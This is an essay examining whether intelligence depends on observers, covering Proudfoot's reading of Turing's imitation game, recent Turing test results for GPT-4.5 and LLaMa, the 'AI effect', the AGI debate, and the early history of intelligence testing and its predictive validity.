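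The formula then depends on who counts as normal. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, repeats the philosopher Crispin Wright's warning that the answer must not be "whatever it takes". If normal observers are simply those who see red things as red, the formula is true but tells us nothing. A similar formula for intelligence would therefore have to describe the observers and the conditions without defining them as the ones that give the right answer.

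### Proudfoot's criterion

Proudfoot finds the missing details in the imitation game. On her reading, Turing held that a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator when they play an unrestricted game in the actual world. Each part of this has a purpose:

- *The actual world.* This excludes machines that could exist only in a thought experiment, such as Ned Block's lookup-table machine. Block himself concedes that its table would be too vast to exist. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing's colleague Max Newman made a similar point about the computer at Manchester. It could find the best move in chess by analysing every possible game, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years.
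- *The unrestricted game.* The conversation can cover almost any subject, so it is a much harder test than the chess game of 1948.
- *The average interrogator.* The judges are ordinary people, and experts on machines are excluded.
- *Appearing intelligent.* The interrogator doesn't have to call the machine clever. She has to mistake it for the human at least as often as interrogators mistake the man for the woman in the first stage.

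Turing treated passing the test as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, because he accepted that an intelligent machine might fail it. A machine that never lied, for example, would fail as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

Proudfoot finds the same pattern in what Turing said about free will. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's proposed computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything. Turing replied that if a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. He admitted that machines often surprised him only because he had calculated in a "hurried, slipshod fashion", and those surprises did not count. On Proudfoot's reading, a machine that learns acts freely if it appears to its teachers to do so, just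 as a machine is intelligent if it appears so to the right interrogators. But the passage also fits the view that surprise is evidence of originality, and poor evidence when it results from carelessness.

### Behaviourist and inductive readings

Most philosophers have taken Turing to be a behaviourist, someone who thinks a machine is intelligent if it behaves as though it is. Proudfoot objects that a behaviourist would give the machine a set of tasks and mark the results. A behaviourist would have no reason to hide the machine, add a human contestant, reward deception, or count the interrogator's mistakes, which may happen only because the interrogator is gullible or the programmer is lucky.

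The philosopher James Moor developed the inductive reading, on which passing the test is good evidence that a machine has the kind of inner processes that thinking consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly takes Turing to claim only that we have good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence if it can carry on a conversation with us. Proudfoot replies that Turing did not intend the game to reveal a machine's inner processes. In the 1952 broadcast, Newman said that, as he understood the test, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method, and Turing did not object.

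This reply is weaker than it looks. Judges at a blind wine tasting can't see the labels, but the year of a wine is still a fact about the wine, and its taste is evidence of the year. The design of the game doesn't favour Proudfoot over Moor either. She says that hiding the machine and including a human contestant help keep bias out of the interrogator's verdict, and anyone who uses the verdict as evidence would want that too.

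The philosopher Peter Millican thinks Turing used the word "emotional" to warn people against prejudice. Turing did describe some objections to thinking machines as "purely emotional" and said they hardly needed refuting. But Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, shows that he also used the word in other ways, such as for the "pleasure" and "pain" signals with which an experimenter could train a simple machine. She is right that the word alone does not imply prejudice, but it does not imply response-dependence either.

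Her best evidence is that Turing treated the question about the game as a variant of the question whether machines can think, and didn't mention any hidden process that the game would be evidence for. Her reading explains this, because the two questions are closely connected if appearing intelligent in the game is enough to be intelligent. But Turing also called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which is strange if he was offering an account of what it means.

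### Wheeler's objection

Wheeler agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but he distinguishes two versions of the idea. On the *transparency* model, being red is just looking red to normal observers in normal conditions. On the *reference-fixing* model, people's responses only pick out a thing whose real nature they may not know. People first identified water as the wet, colourless, tasteless stuff, but something is water because it is H₂O. A strange sample of H₂O that didn't look or feel like water would still be water, and fool's gold is not gold, however much it looks like it.

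Proudfoot considers it anachronistic to ask which version Turing held. Wheeler argues that she is committed to the transparency model, because she denies that any discovery about a machine's inner computation could show that it is intelligent. He thinks Turing held the reference-fixing model. On this model, a machine provisionally counts as intelligent because of an interrogator's verdict, but its intelligence ultimately depends on whether it processes information in the right way. Brains and computers could both do so even though they are made of different materials.

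One of Wheeler's reasons for preferring this model involves an AI expert who understands a program so well that she refuses to call it intelligent, although it convinces average interrogators. Wheeler thinks Turing would consider her mistaken. On the transparency model, she is mistaken only because she disagrees with people who know less than she does, whereas on the reference-fixing model she is mistaken about the nature of intelligence, as a chemist might be about the nature of water.

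He also sees a danger of circularity. The transparency model explains redness by sensations of red, which can occur without anything being red. But it explains a machine's intelligence by an interrogator's judgement, and judging itself takes intelligence. Finally, under the reference-fixing model, people could withdraw the verdict that a machine is intelligent if it passed the test but engineers then found that it worked in a way that had nothing to do with intelligence.

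These are good reasons to prefer the reference-fixing model, but on that model intelligence is no more observer-dependent than water is. Being H₂O doesn't consist in anyone's response, even though people used their responses to identify it. So if Wheeler is right about Turing, Turing did not think that intelligence depends on us.

His reading of Turing is doubtful. None of the passages he relies on mentions a hidden nature of intelligence that could prove the interrogators wrong. He points out that Turing gave the properties of the object as much weight as the observer's state of mind, but the transparency model also takes the object's properties into account, since the surface of a tomato helps determine how it looks. A hidden nature would also have to be something that the interrogators' verdicts pick out. Chemists found a single structure in nearly everything that people called water,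 but if the machines that pass the test turn out to work in many unrelated ways, they will have no such structure in common.

### Proudfoot's defence

Proudfoot does not discuss Wheeler in her 2020 paper, which appeared in the same journal volume as his, but her argument there confirms that she would not accept his version. She argues that if intelligence is response-dependent, no inner processing is enough for it, in a machine or in a brain. She contrasts this with Searle's view that computing depends on an observer and thinking does not. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing thinks that the machine really does compute, but that whether it thinks depends partly on an observer.

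Her criterion doesn't support such a strong conclusion by itself. It describes one way for a computer to qualify as intelligent, and leaves open whether the right kind of inner processing would be another. To rule that out, she has to go back to the 1948 sentence and read it as a statement about what intelligence is. Wheeler reads it the same way when he suggests that "regard" there means "rightly regard". If the word only means "regard", the argument against inner processing loses its main support.

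In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot (2022) mentions Wheeler's objection but leaves her answer to a later paper. She does reply to other critics, including Bernardo Gonçalves, who objects that an interrogator's response is merely subjective. Proudfoot concedes that Turing's criterion is subjective if "objective" means independent of minds. But "objective" can also mean free from personal bias, and she argues that the game was designed to make judgements objective in this sense. For instance, some people readily see a mind in any machine that talks, but in the three-player game this tendency should affect how they judge the machine and the human equally over many rounds.

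Gonçalves also objects that if the interrogator's response is what counts, engineers should build machines "simply to deceive". Proudfoot answers that there is no reason to expect such machines to do better than others, particularly if they rely on canned remarks.

### Can everyone be wrong?

Proudfoot's criterion allows for widespread error. Suppose everyone believes that no machine can think, and a machine then passes the test in a few hundred games. By her criterion the machine is intelligent, and anyone who disagrees is wrong, including experts and any single interrogator who saw through it. Shlomo Danziger, by contrast, reads Turing as saying that a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as potentially intelligent, which would mean that society could not be wrong. Proudfoot replies that Turing mocked the idea of a Gallup poll, so he is unlikely to have left the matter to public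 opinion.

Everyone can also be wrong about a machine that fails, since failing doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. But average interrogators, as a group, cannot be wrong about the intelligence of a machine that passes. If they mistake it for a human being often enough, that mistake makes it intelligent, and nothing anyone discovers about it later can change this.

The cybernetician Gordon Pask defined intelligence as something that an external observer ascribes to a conversation. Turing's interrogator takes part in the conversation and judges the other participants, whereas Pask's observer stands outside it and judges the exchange as a whole. On this definition, a lively discussion between a person and a chatbot could be intelligent even if no one could say how much of the intelligence belongs to the chatbot. Pask's definition refers to an observer more directly than Proudfoot's criterion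 does, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular machine is intelligent.

Proudfoot's criterion also seems to make intelligence vary with the interrogators. If people became better at recognising machines, a program that used to pass would start to fail without having changed. Proudfoot can reply that failure proves nothing, and that the program was shown to be intelligent when it passed. But an identical program written a few years later would have no such proof. To treat the two alike, she would have to say which generation of interrogators counts as average.

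### Language models in the imitation game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run several versions of the test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the most successful version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for human participants. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), people talked for five minutes to one partner, either a person or a program. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

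Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the three-player game. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which of the two they thought was human. They analysed 1,023 of these games.

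The programs were two language models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and two others for comparison. One was the older model GPT-4o and the other was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that works by simple rules. All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some recent news and information about the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received instructions to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often the interrogators picked each program as the human:

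| Program | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If the interrogators had guessed at random, each program would have won about half its games. Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from the human. By this standard, both models passed with the persona. GPT-4.5 did better than chance in both groups, so interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the actual person.

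Whether LLaMa passed without the persona depended on who the interrogators were. It passed with Prolific participants, winning 47% of its games, which is not significantly below chance, but failed with students, winning only 26%. Neither group consisted of experts on machines, so both seem to meet Turing's description of the average interrogator. Participants' knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots did not consistently predict how well they did.

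### Does the game test whether a machine appears intelligent?

The interrogators had to say which witness was human. In the formula for red, the observer's response is that the thing looks red, so the corresponding response here should be that the machine appears intelligent. But a witness can seem human without seeming intelligent, or seem intelligent without seeming human. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. One chose a witness because it had made an error, which "made Witness B feel more human". Another chose ELIZA over a real person, explaining, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile."

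A witness could therefore win by seeming friendlier or less knowledgeable than the other. Turing's own sample answer already used this tactic by giving an incorrect sum after a delay. Proudfoot can say that "appears intelligent" is a technical term in her criterion that means winning often enough, which is how Wheeler understands her. But then the criterion moves away from the 1948 passage, where Turing wrote about the temptation to "imagine intelligence" in a thing. The problem is clearer with the human witnesses, who lost 73% of their games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, though nobody would conclude that they appeared unintelligent.

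### One model, two prompts

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. Proudfoot's criterion does not quite imply that the model became intelligent when somebody told it to use slang, because the criterion applies only to programs that pass. If the model and its instructions together count as one system, then by this criterion the system with the persona is intelligent, and the system without it may or may not be. If the model alone is the system, it has passed the test, and its failures with other instructions don't count against it, just as an actor's failure in one role doesn't show that he cannot act.

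The criterion avoids a contradiction only because it gives a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. If Proudfoot added "and only if", as in the formula for red, the system without the persona would not be intelligent, although it has the same model and could solve the same problems. The persona gave the model a manner of speaking, and it is hard to believe that whether a system is intelligent depends on that.

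These results also bear on Proudfoot's reply to Gonçalves. ELIZA, which relies on simple rules, won only 23% of its games, so she was right that crude tricks don't work well. But better instructions for pretending to be human roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. An engineer who wanted to pass the test would therefore have good reason to work on deception, at least once the model was capable.

### How long should the game last?

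Turing mentioned five minutes of questioning only in a prediction, though he is often said to have required it. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this prediction is separate from the test, and Proudfoot notes that Turing never said how long the game should be. Across both groups, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached the predicted level even without the persona, because interrogators identified them correctly 64% and 62% of the time.

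Proudfoot's criterion requires more than this. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. Interrogators could raise any subject, so the game was unrestricted in one sense. But Turing chose questions and answers because they let an interrogator explore "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and a few messages of small talk don't do that. A machine that passes a game of eight messages might fail a much longer one.

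The experiment also had no first stage with a man and a woman. Jones and Bergen compared each program with random guessing, whereas Proudfoot's criterion compares it with how often the man passes for the woman. GPT-4.5 would pass even without the persona if men succeeded in only 30% of games, and it would fail even with the persona if they succeeded in 80%.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with longer conversations and a man-imitates-woman stage, but they would still have to choose the length. If a model passed in five minutes and failed in an hour, Proudfoot could not say whether it had met her criterion until someone decided which game was the right one, and no one could decide that from the interrogators' responses.

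## Does behaviour stop being intelligent once we understand it?

By Proudfoot's criterion, a machine that convinces enough average interrogators is intelligent, and nothing anyone later learns about its workings can change that. In practice, though, people often stop calling something intelligent once they find out how it works, as Turing expected of a man who had found out the rules of an object's behaviour. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam base their account of intelligence on this change of mind.

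Desmond and Haslam think "intelligence" is a label that people put on separate traits, such as tool use, planning and communication, which helped our ancestors survive. These traits arose at different times. For example, our ancestors were using sharp stone tools about 3.4 million years ago, but writing is less than 10,000 years old. The traits now occur together almost only in humans, so we treat them as one thing. They compare intelligence to beauty, and also to a rainbow, which involves real light and real water but appears only to someone standing in the right place.

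### From surprise to explanation

An early human ancestor who faced a leopard alone would probably die. One who had noticed how her neighbours survived leopards, perhaps by getting to high ground or sharpening a stick, had a better chance. Desmond and Haslam argue that people therefore evolved to notice good solutions, and that they do so through surprise. Their account has five steps:

1. *Expectation.* An observer has some idea of what a person, an animal or a machine can do.
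2. *Surprise.* It achieves something she did not expect.
3. *Attribution.* She calls it intelligent.
4. *Explanation.* She learns how it does it.
5. *Withdrawal.* The behaviour no longer surprises her, so she stops calling it intelligent, or calls it less so.

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, and Knowable Magazine reports that they plan attacks involving long detours. A *Portia* can work out a route to its prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. This surprises anyone who thought spiders could not use a mental map. But as Desmond and Haslam point out, the discovery changes only what we expect of the spiders, which were taking these detours before we knew about them.

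The California ground squirrel looks ingenious when it chews shed rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its body, which hides its scent from snakes, but stupid when it freezes in front of oncoming cars. Desmond and Haslam say that both are rigid responses that usually keep the squirrel alive. Freezing helps because many of its natural predators detect movement. They conclude that we "hallucinate intelligence", crediting the squirrel with it only when the result of its behaviour surprises us.

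Desmond and Haslam also say that people are prone to "false positives", but a false positive is a mistake, and a mistake requires a correct answer. If being intelligent meant surprising someone with a solution, a person impressed by the squirrel could not be wrong. They might reply that her mistake is to assume that the squirrel has other human abilities too. In their example, people may assume that a sea otter that uses tools can also count or plan ahead. However, whether an otter can count doesn't depend on how surprised anyone is.

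### The AI effect

People seem to go through the same steps with machines. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Desmond and Haslam quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which people attached less importance to after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result got little attention.

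Desmond and Haslam think this happens because surprise wears off. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter instead thinks people redefine "real intelligence" to keep something special for humans. If he is right, people who understand a machine's methods and a person's equally well should be quicker to stop calling the machine intelligent.

Tesler's remark would be a strange definition of intelligence, because Kasparov's chess would have stopped being intelligent when a machine learned to play as well, even if he went on playing as before.

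### Brooks's robots

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) argued against the idea that intelligence sits in one particular part of a system. His robots had no central control and no complete internal map. Simple processes, such as one for avoiding obstacles, ran side by side, and sensible behaviour emerged from their interaction. He cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had looked for the "heart" of a program and found only "senseless loops and sequences of trivial operations". Brooks concluded that we can judge intelligence only from a system's total behaviour and how it appears in relation to the environment. His statement that "Intelligence is in the eye of the observer" resembles the claim Desmond and Haslam made decades later, but he was arguing about where in a system intelligence is found.

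The word "appears" suggests an observer, but on the same page Brooks writes that interaction with the world determines intelligence. He wanted his robots to work equally well when their sensors drifted, when visitors walked past and when someone moved the furniture. Whether a robot manages this doesn't depend on what the visitors think of it. In practice, then, his view is close to *I*(system; goals and environments).

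Brooks understood how his robots worked, because he had designed them, and he still called them intelligent. Anyone who stops calling a program intelligent because its parts do only trivial things has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people, whose individual neurons aren't intelligent either.

### Does news about AI change people's standards?

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo's victories at Go, they tended to turn to what the program couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the two researchers tested this reaction at Stanford. They listed 20 human attributes. AI could also do ten of them to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling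 love. The 200 people they surveyed rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was much larger for the second ten.

In the main test, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and about 400 others read about the remarkable qualities of trees. Both groups then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

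Santoro and Monin had also expected people to lower their ratings of the attributes that humans share with AI, but they didn't. They call their result the "AI effect", although it differs from the one Tesler described. Their participants rated love and humour as more important, but didn't rate logic as less important. They were also rating what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent. The experiments therefore give some support to Hofstadter's idea that people look for ways to stay special, but they don't show anyone withdrawing the word "intelligent". In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin add that the experiments took place before ChatGPT made language models widely known. People who use such models every day might react differently.

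*Moving the Goal Posts*, a study of art, reports a similar change. People who had first evaluated a sculpture made by AI were more likely to judge a human-made one by criteria that apply less to AI. In both studies, people changed how much weight they gave to different qualities. This can change an overall verdict, as it did for agents A and B, even when performance stays the same.

### Who moved the standard?

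Early in 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think critics demand more of machines than of people. They argue that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use, which are adequate conversation, expert performance such as solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery, a standard hardly any human would meet. Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the first two levels.

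In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse the other side of lowering the standard. Citing Legg and Hutter's definition, they say that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence across a wide range of environments. They argue that some researchers have replaced this with high scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and that Chen and colleagues' conclusion depends on this change.

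It is hard to say which standard came first. Scientific American treats AGI as an example of people raising the standard, since the term dates from 1997 and became popular in the 2000s. On that account, the standard that Quattrociocchi and colleagues defend as the original would itself have replaced a lower one.

Other critics found that Chen and colleagues change standards within their own argument. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noted that they first define AGI as the ability to perform almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics object that some of these tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues dismiss the objection as biased towards humans, although their own definition used humans as the standard.

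Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a similar problem. They object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. But the definition they cite, from Legg and Hutter, doesn't depend on how an agent gets its results. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can reply that the process matters because it affects how the system will perform in unfamiliar situations, but that is a claim about performance, which researchers can test.

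The two sides could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the label, and the label can matter a great deal. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Its verdict would affect the companies' rights but not the model's ability to solve problems.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

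If surprise made something intelligent, random behaviour would be very intelligent. Information theorists measure the surprise of an event with probability *p* as

surprisal = log₂ (1 ÷ *p*).

Suppose a program chooses at random among 32 legal chess moves. For someone who knows this, each move has a surprisal of 5 bits. If a commentator gives a grandmaster's next move a probability of one half, that move has a surprisal of only 1 bit. The random program's move is five times as surprising, although the program plays very badly.

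Desmond and Haslam have an answer to this, because they require surprise at an outcome that something has achieved. They mention AlphaGo's unexpected 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. But if a surprising move has to contribute to a success, we can ask whether the surprise is needed.

Yudkowsky's argument about strong players suggests that it isn't. Someone watching a much better chess player usually can't predict the moves, because if she always could, she could play equally well herself. But she can predict who will win. The Elo system turns this into a number:

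expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

A chess program rated 3600 should score about 0.99 points per game against a champion rated 2800, counting a draw as half a point, so its victory would surprise nobody. A program that plays random moves would predictably lose. Both programs' moves are hard to predict, but the programs differ in how often they win.

A chess program can play well even if its moves are predictable. Someone with its code could, in principle, work out every move, but reading the code wouldn't lower the program's rating. An opponent might use the code to find a weakness, and the rating could then fall, but only because the program had started losing games.

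### Success at what?

A defender of the surprise account can ask what counts as success, and who decides. People invented chess and chose what counts as winning. Grasses have spread around the world without planning, yet nobody calls them intelligent. Desmond and Haslam wonder whether a mantis shrimp, which sees an extraordinary range of colours, would care that we can beat it at checkers. They think that asking whether an animal is intelligent amounts to asking whether it succeeds in the ways we do.

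This is a good reason to be careful about ranking species, and it raises again the problem of who chooses the tasks. But it makes success depend on a standard, not on whether anyone is surprised. If the goal were to spread across a continent, a grass would score the same however familiar we became with it.

The defender could also say that she is only describing how people use the word, and the five steps may well describe that use correctly. But if biologists fully explained *Portia*'s detours, people might stop calling the spider intelligent even though it would still catch as much prey as before.

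### When it is right to change our minds

Sometimes an explanation does give us a good reason to think less of an ability. Suppose a woman instantly says that 9,991 is 97 × 103. This is impressive until she explains that 9,991 is 100² − 3², which equals (100 − 3) × (100 + 3). The trick is quick only when the two factors are close together. If we assumed she could factor any four-digit number, we overestimated her, and we can check this by giving her another one.

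Quattrociocchi and colleagues give several examples of tests that turned out to require less ability than people had thought. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including new ones, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. Some medical AI models still answer accurately when key information is missing, which suggests that they don't need that information to pass the test. The same models become unreliable after small changes to the test.

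The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, explains why it can be reasonable to treat a machine differently from a person who gives the same answers. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but if she learns that someone has been making convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours, so a good answer from a person is better evidence than the same answer from a machine that it was produced in something like the way we would produce it. Maudlin and Block deny that a look-up table could be intelligent, and Legg and Hutter disagree, but neither view depends on whether the table surprises anyone.

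Chess was a similar case. In people, as Desmond and Haslam point out, abilities such as language and planning develop together, so one is good evidence of another. But a machine beat Kasparov without having the rest of a chess champion's mind, so those who had expected otherwise were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence in machines.

We have reason to lower our estimate of a system's ability if an explanation of its behaviour shows that it will do worse than we expected on other tasks. If the squirrel's freezing is a fixed response, for example, it will probably freeze in front of the next car too. When Kasparov learned that Deep Blue had calculated its pawn sacrifice to the end, he had reason to doubt that it would make such a sacrifice when the benefit lay too far ahead to calculate. But the move was as good as it had been when he thought it showed a new kind of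 intelligence.

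## Do intelligence tests measure more than people's opinion of who is clever?

The psychologists who first tried to measure intelligence relied on observers, because they had little else to compare their results with. The psychologist Charles Spearman reviewed their work in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). In 1891, for example, the anthropologist Franz Boas tested the sight, hearing and memory of 1,500 schoolchildren and compared the results with their teachers' estimates of how bright they were. Two years later, a researcher called Dresslar gave 173 children objects of equal weight but different sizes. The larger object usually feels lighter, and this illusion was strongest in the children whom teachers had classed as "bright". Dresslar concluded that intelligent children associate size and weight more strongly, but his conclusion depended on the teachers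 having classified the children correctly.

If agreeing with teachers were the only thing that made a test good, a perfect test would just repeat the teachers' opinion.

### Testing instead of asking

In Paris, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon wanted to identify children who needed special classes, and they didn't trust the adults who usually made that decision. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) complained that doctors listened to the parents and scarcely looked at the child. He expected that a doctor picking out the backward children from a mixed group would make many mistakes. Parents who wanted their child to stay in an ordinary school would tell the doctor that the child understood everything, while those who wanted free board and lodging in an institution might teach the child to pretend not to.

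Binet and Simon answered with a series of short tests of increasing difficulty. In one of the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match to see whether the child's eyes follow it. In another, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a similar piece of white wood by sight. The examiner ignores whether the child can read or write, and the examination lasts no more than 20 minutes. Binet's scale put children in order and showed how many years ahead or behind they were, but he did not claim to measure intelligence as one measures a length.

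Observers still influenced the scale. Binet and Simon tried out their tests on children whom somebody had already classed as normal or subnormal, and discarded many of the tests. Binet also decided that the essential part of intelligence was judgement, or good sense. He placed one girl very low because she lacked judgement, even though her memory was far better than his own. Someone who valued memory more could have built a different scale.

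In a village school, Spearman asked for a ranking of the 24 oldest children by "brightness" at school work. He then asked the oldest child to rank the others by "sharpness and common sense out of school". As she left the house, the second oldest came in to make another list, so that the two could not confer. Spearman measured agreement between rankings by their correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The rankings of the children's intelligence had an average correlation of 0.55.

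Spearman had asked the judges to ignore the children's ages, and they expected no difficulty. But between the ages of 10 and 14, older children tended to be ranked higher. Spearman thought that either the judges were biased without knowing it, or intelligence temporarily declined at around eleven. The first explanation seems much more likely.

In an expensive preparatory school, Spearman used examinations instead. The boys' results in one set of examinations correlated 0.95 with their results in another. He concluded that examinations were far more consistent than teachers' impressions, but added that this consistency didn't show whether they tested the right thing.

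### Why unlike tests agree

Spearman also gave 33 boys at the preparatory school a hearing test. They heard 48 pairs of tones and wrote down which tone in each pair was higher. He marked their answers long before he received their school results, so he could not have been influenced by knowing who was supposed to be clever. The table shows some of the correlations he found after adjusting the school results for age. The correlations for pitch come from the 22 boys who were taking music lessons.

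| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – |

All the correlations are positive, so boys who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others. Classics has the highest correlations with everything else, and pitch has the lowest.

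One can reproduce this pattern by supposing that all four results depend partly on one common factor, and giving each a number for how strongly it depends on it. Let these numbers be 0.96 for classics, 0.82 for English, 0.74 for mathematics and 0.67 for pitch. If the common factor is the only thing connecting them, the correlation between any two should be the product of their numbers. For English and mathematics, that is

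0.82 × 0.74 ≈ 0.61,

and Spearman observed 0.64. For English and pitch, the product is 0.55 and the observed figure is 0.54. All six products are within 0.05 of the observed correlations.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor that accounts for this *g*, the general factor. To estimate a person's *g*, they combine the person's results on many tests, giving more weight to the tests that depend more strongly on *g*. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), an exchange between the intelligence researchers Richard Haier, James Flynn and Robert Sternberg, Haier says that *g* accounts for at least half the differences among people on intelligence tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as verbal or spatial ability.

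*g* summarizes correlations but doesn't show what causes them. Spearman himself pointed out that two men's fortunes may rise and fall together because they own shares in the same company, but that a correlation can also come from a more complicated interaction. Children might do well at both classics and mathematics because of some property of their brains, because their parents help them with both, or because both subjects use many of the same smaller skills. *g* is compatible with all three explanations.

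Spearman also claimed too much for his hearing test. After correcting his figures for measurement error, he concluded that general intelligence and the general ability to tell sensations apart were perfectly correlated. Two of his calculations gave 1.01 and 1.04, although no real correlation can be greater than 1. He also had to explain away experiments at Columbia University that found no appreciable correlation between mental tests and students' intelligence.

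Still, the correlations give tests some independence from teachers' opinions. Researchers discovered that the abilities people call "clever" go together, which we would have no reason to expect if the word were just a label for an arbitrary collection of abilities, as Desmond and Haslam suggest. Selection explains part of this, since a tester who keeps only the tests whose results match teachers' opinions will end up with tests whose results correlate. But Spearman did not choose the school's subjects for their correlations, and nobody's opinion of the boys affected their marks on the hearing test.

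### What scores predict

Predicting later outcomes might also be evidence that a test measures more than opinion. Neisser and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns*, concluded that scores predict school achievement and occupational status moderately well. School achievement is the less independent evidence, because teachers award many of the grades. They may give a child who seems clever higher marks for the same essay, or more help in learning to write it. Teachers' impressions have less influence on marks for Latin grammar or arithmetic.

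The best-known estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance is 0.51, published by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain why they had reduced this to 0.31 the year before. The dispute is about a correction for range restriction. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but the correlation between height and skill among professional players may be small because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, if a company hires only people with high test scores, the correlation between scores and performance will be lower among its employees than it would be among all applicants, so researchers adjust the figure upwards.

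But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had almost never chosen by that test. Their scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so they needed little correction. Earlier researchers had applied the same large correction to these studies as to the others. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no good basis for one. This may leave some estimates a little too low, but they argue that it is safer than a large correction taken from a different kind of study.

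The new figure is an average of studies whose results differed. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation is above 0.13 in about nine settings out of ten. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the average for studies from this century even lower, at 0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so test scores account for about 26% of the differences in rated performance if the correlation is 0.51, 10% if it is 0.31 and 5% if it is 0.22.

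In Sackett and colleagues' table, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, predict job performance better than tests of mental ability do, with a correlation of 0.42. Unstructured interviews do worse than the tests, at 0.19. The result for structured interviews doesn't mean that interviewers judge intelligence better than the tests measure it, because doing a job well also takes knowledge, experience and effort.

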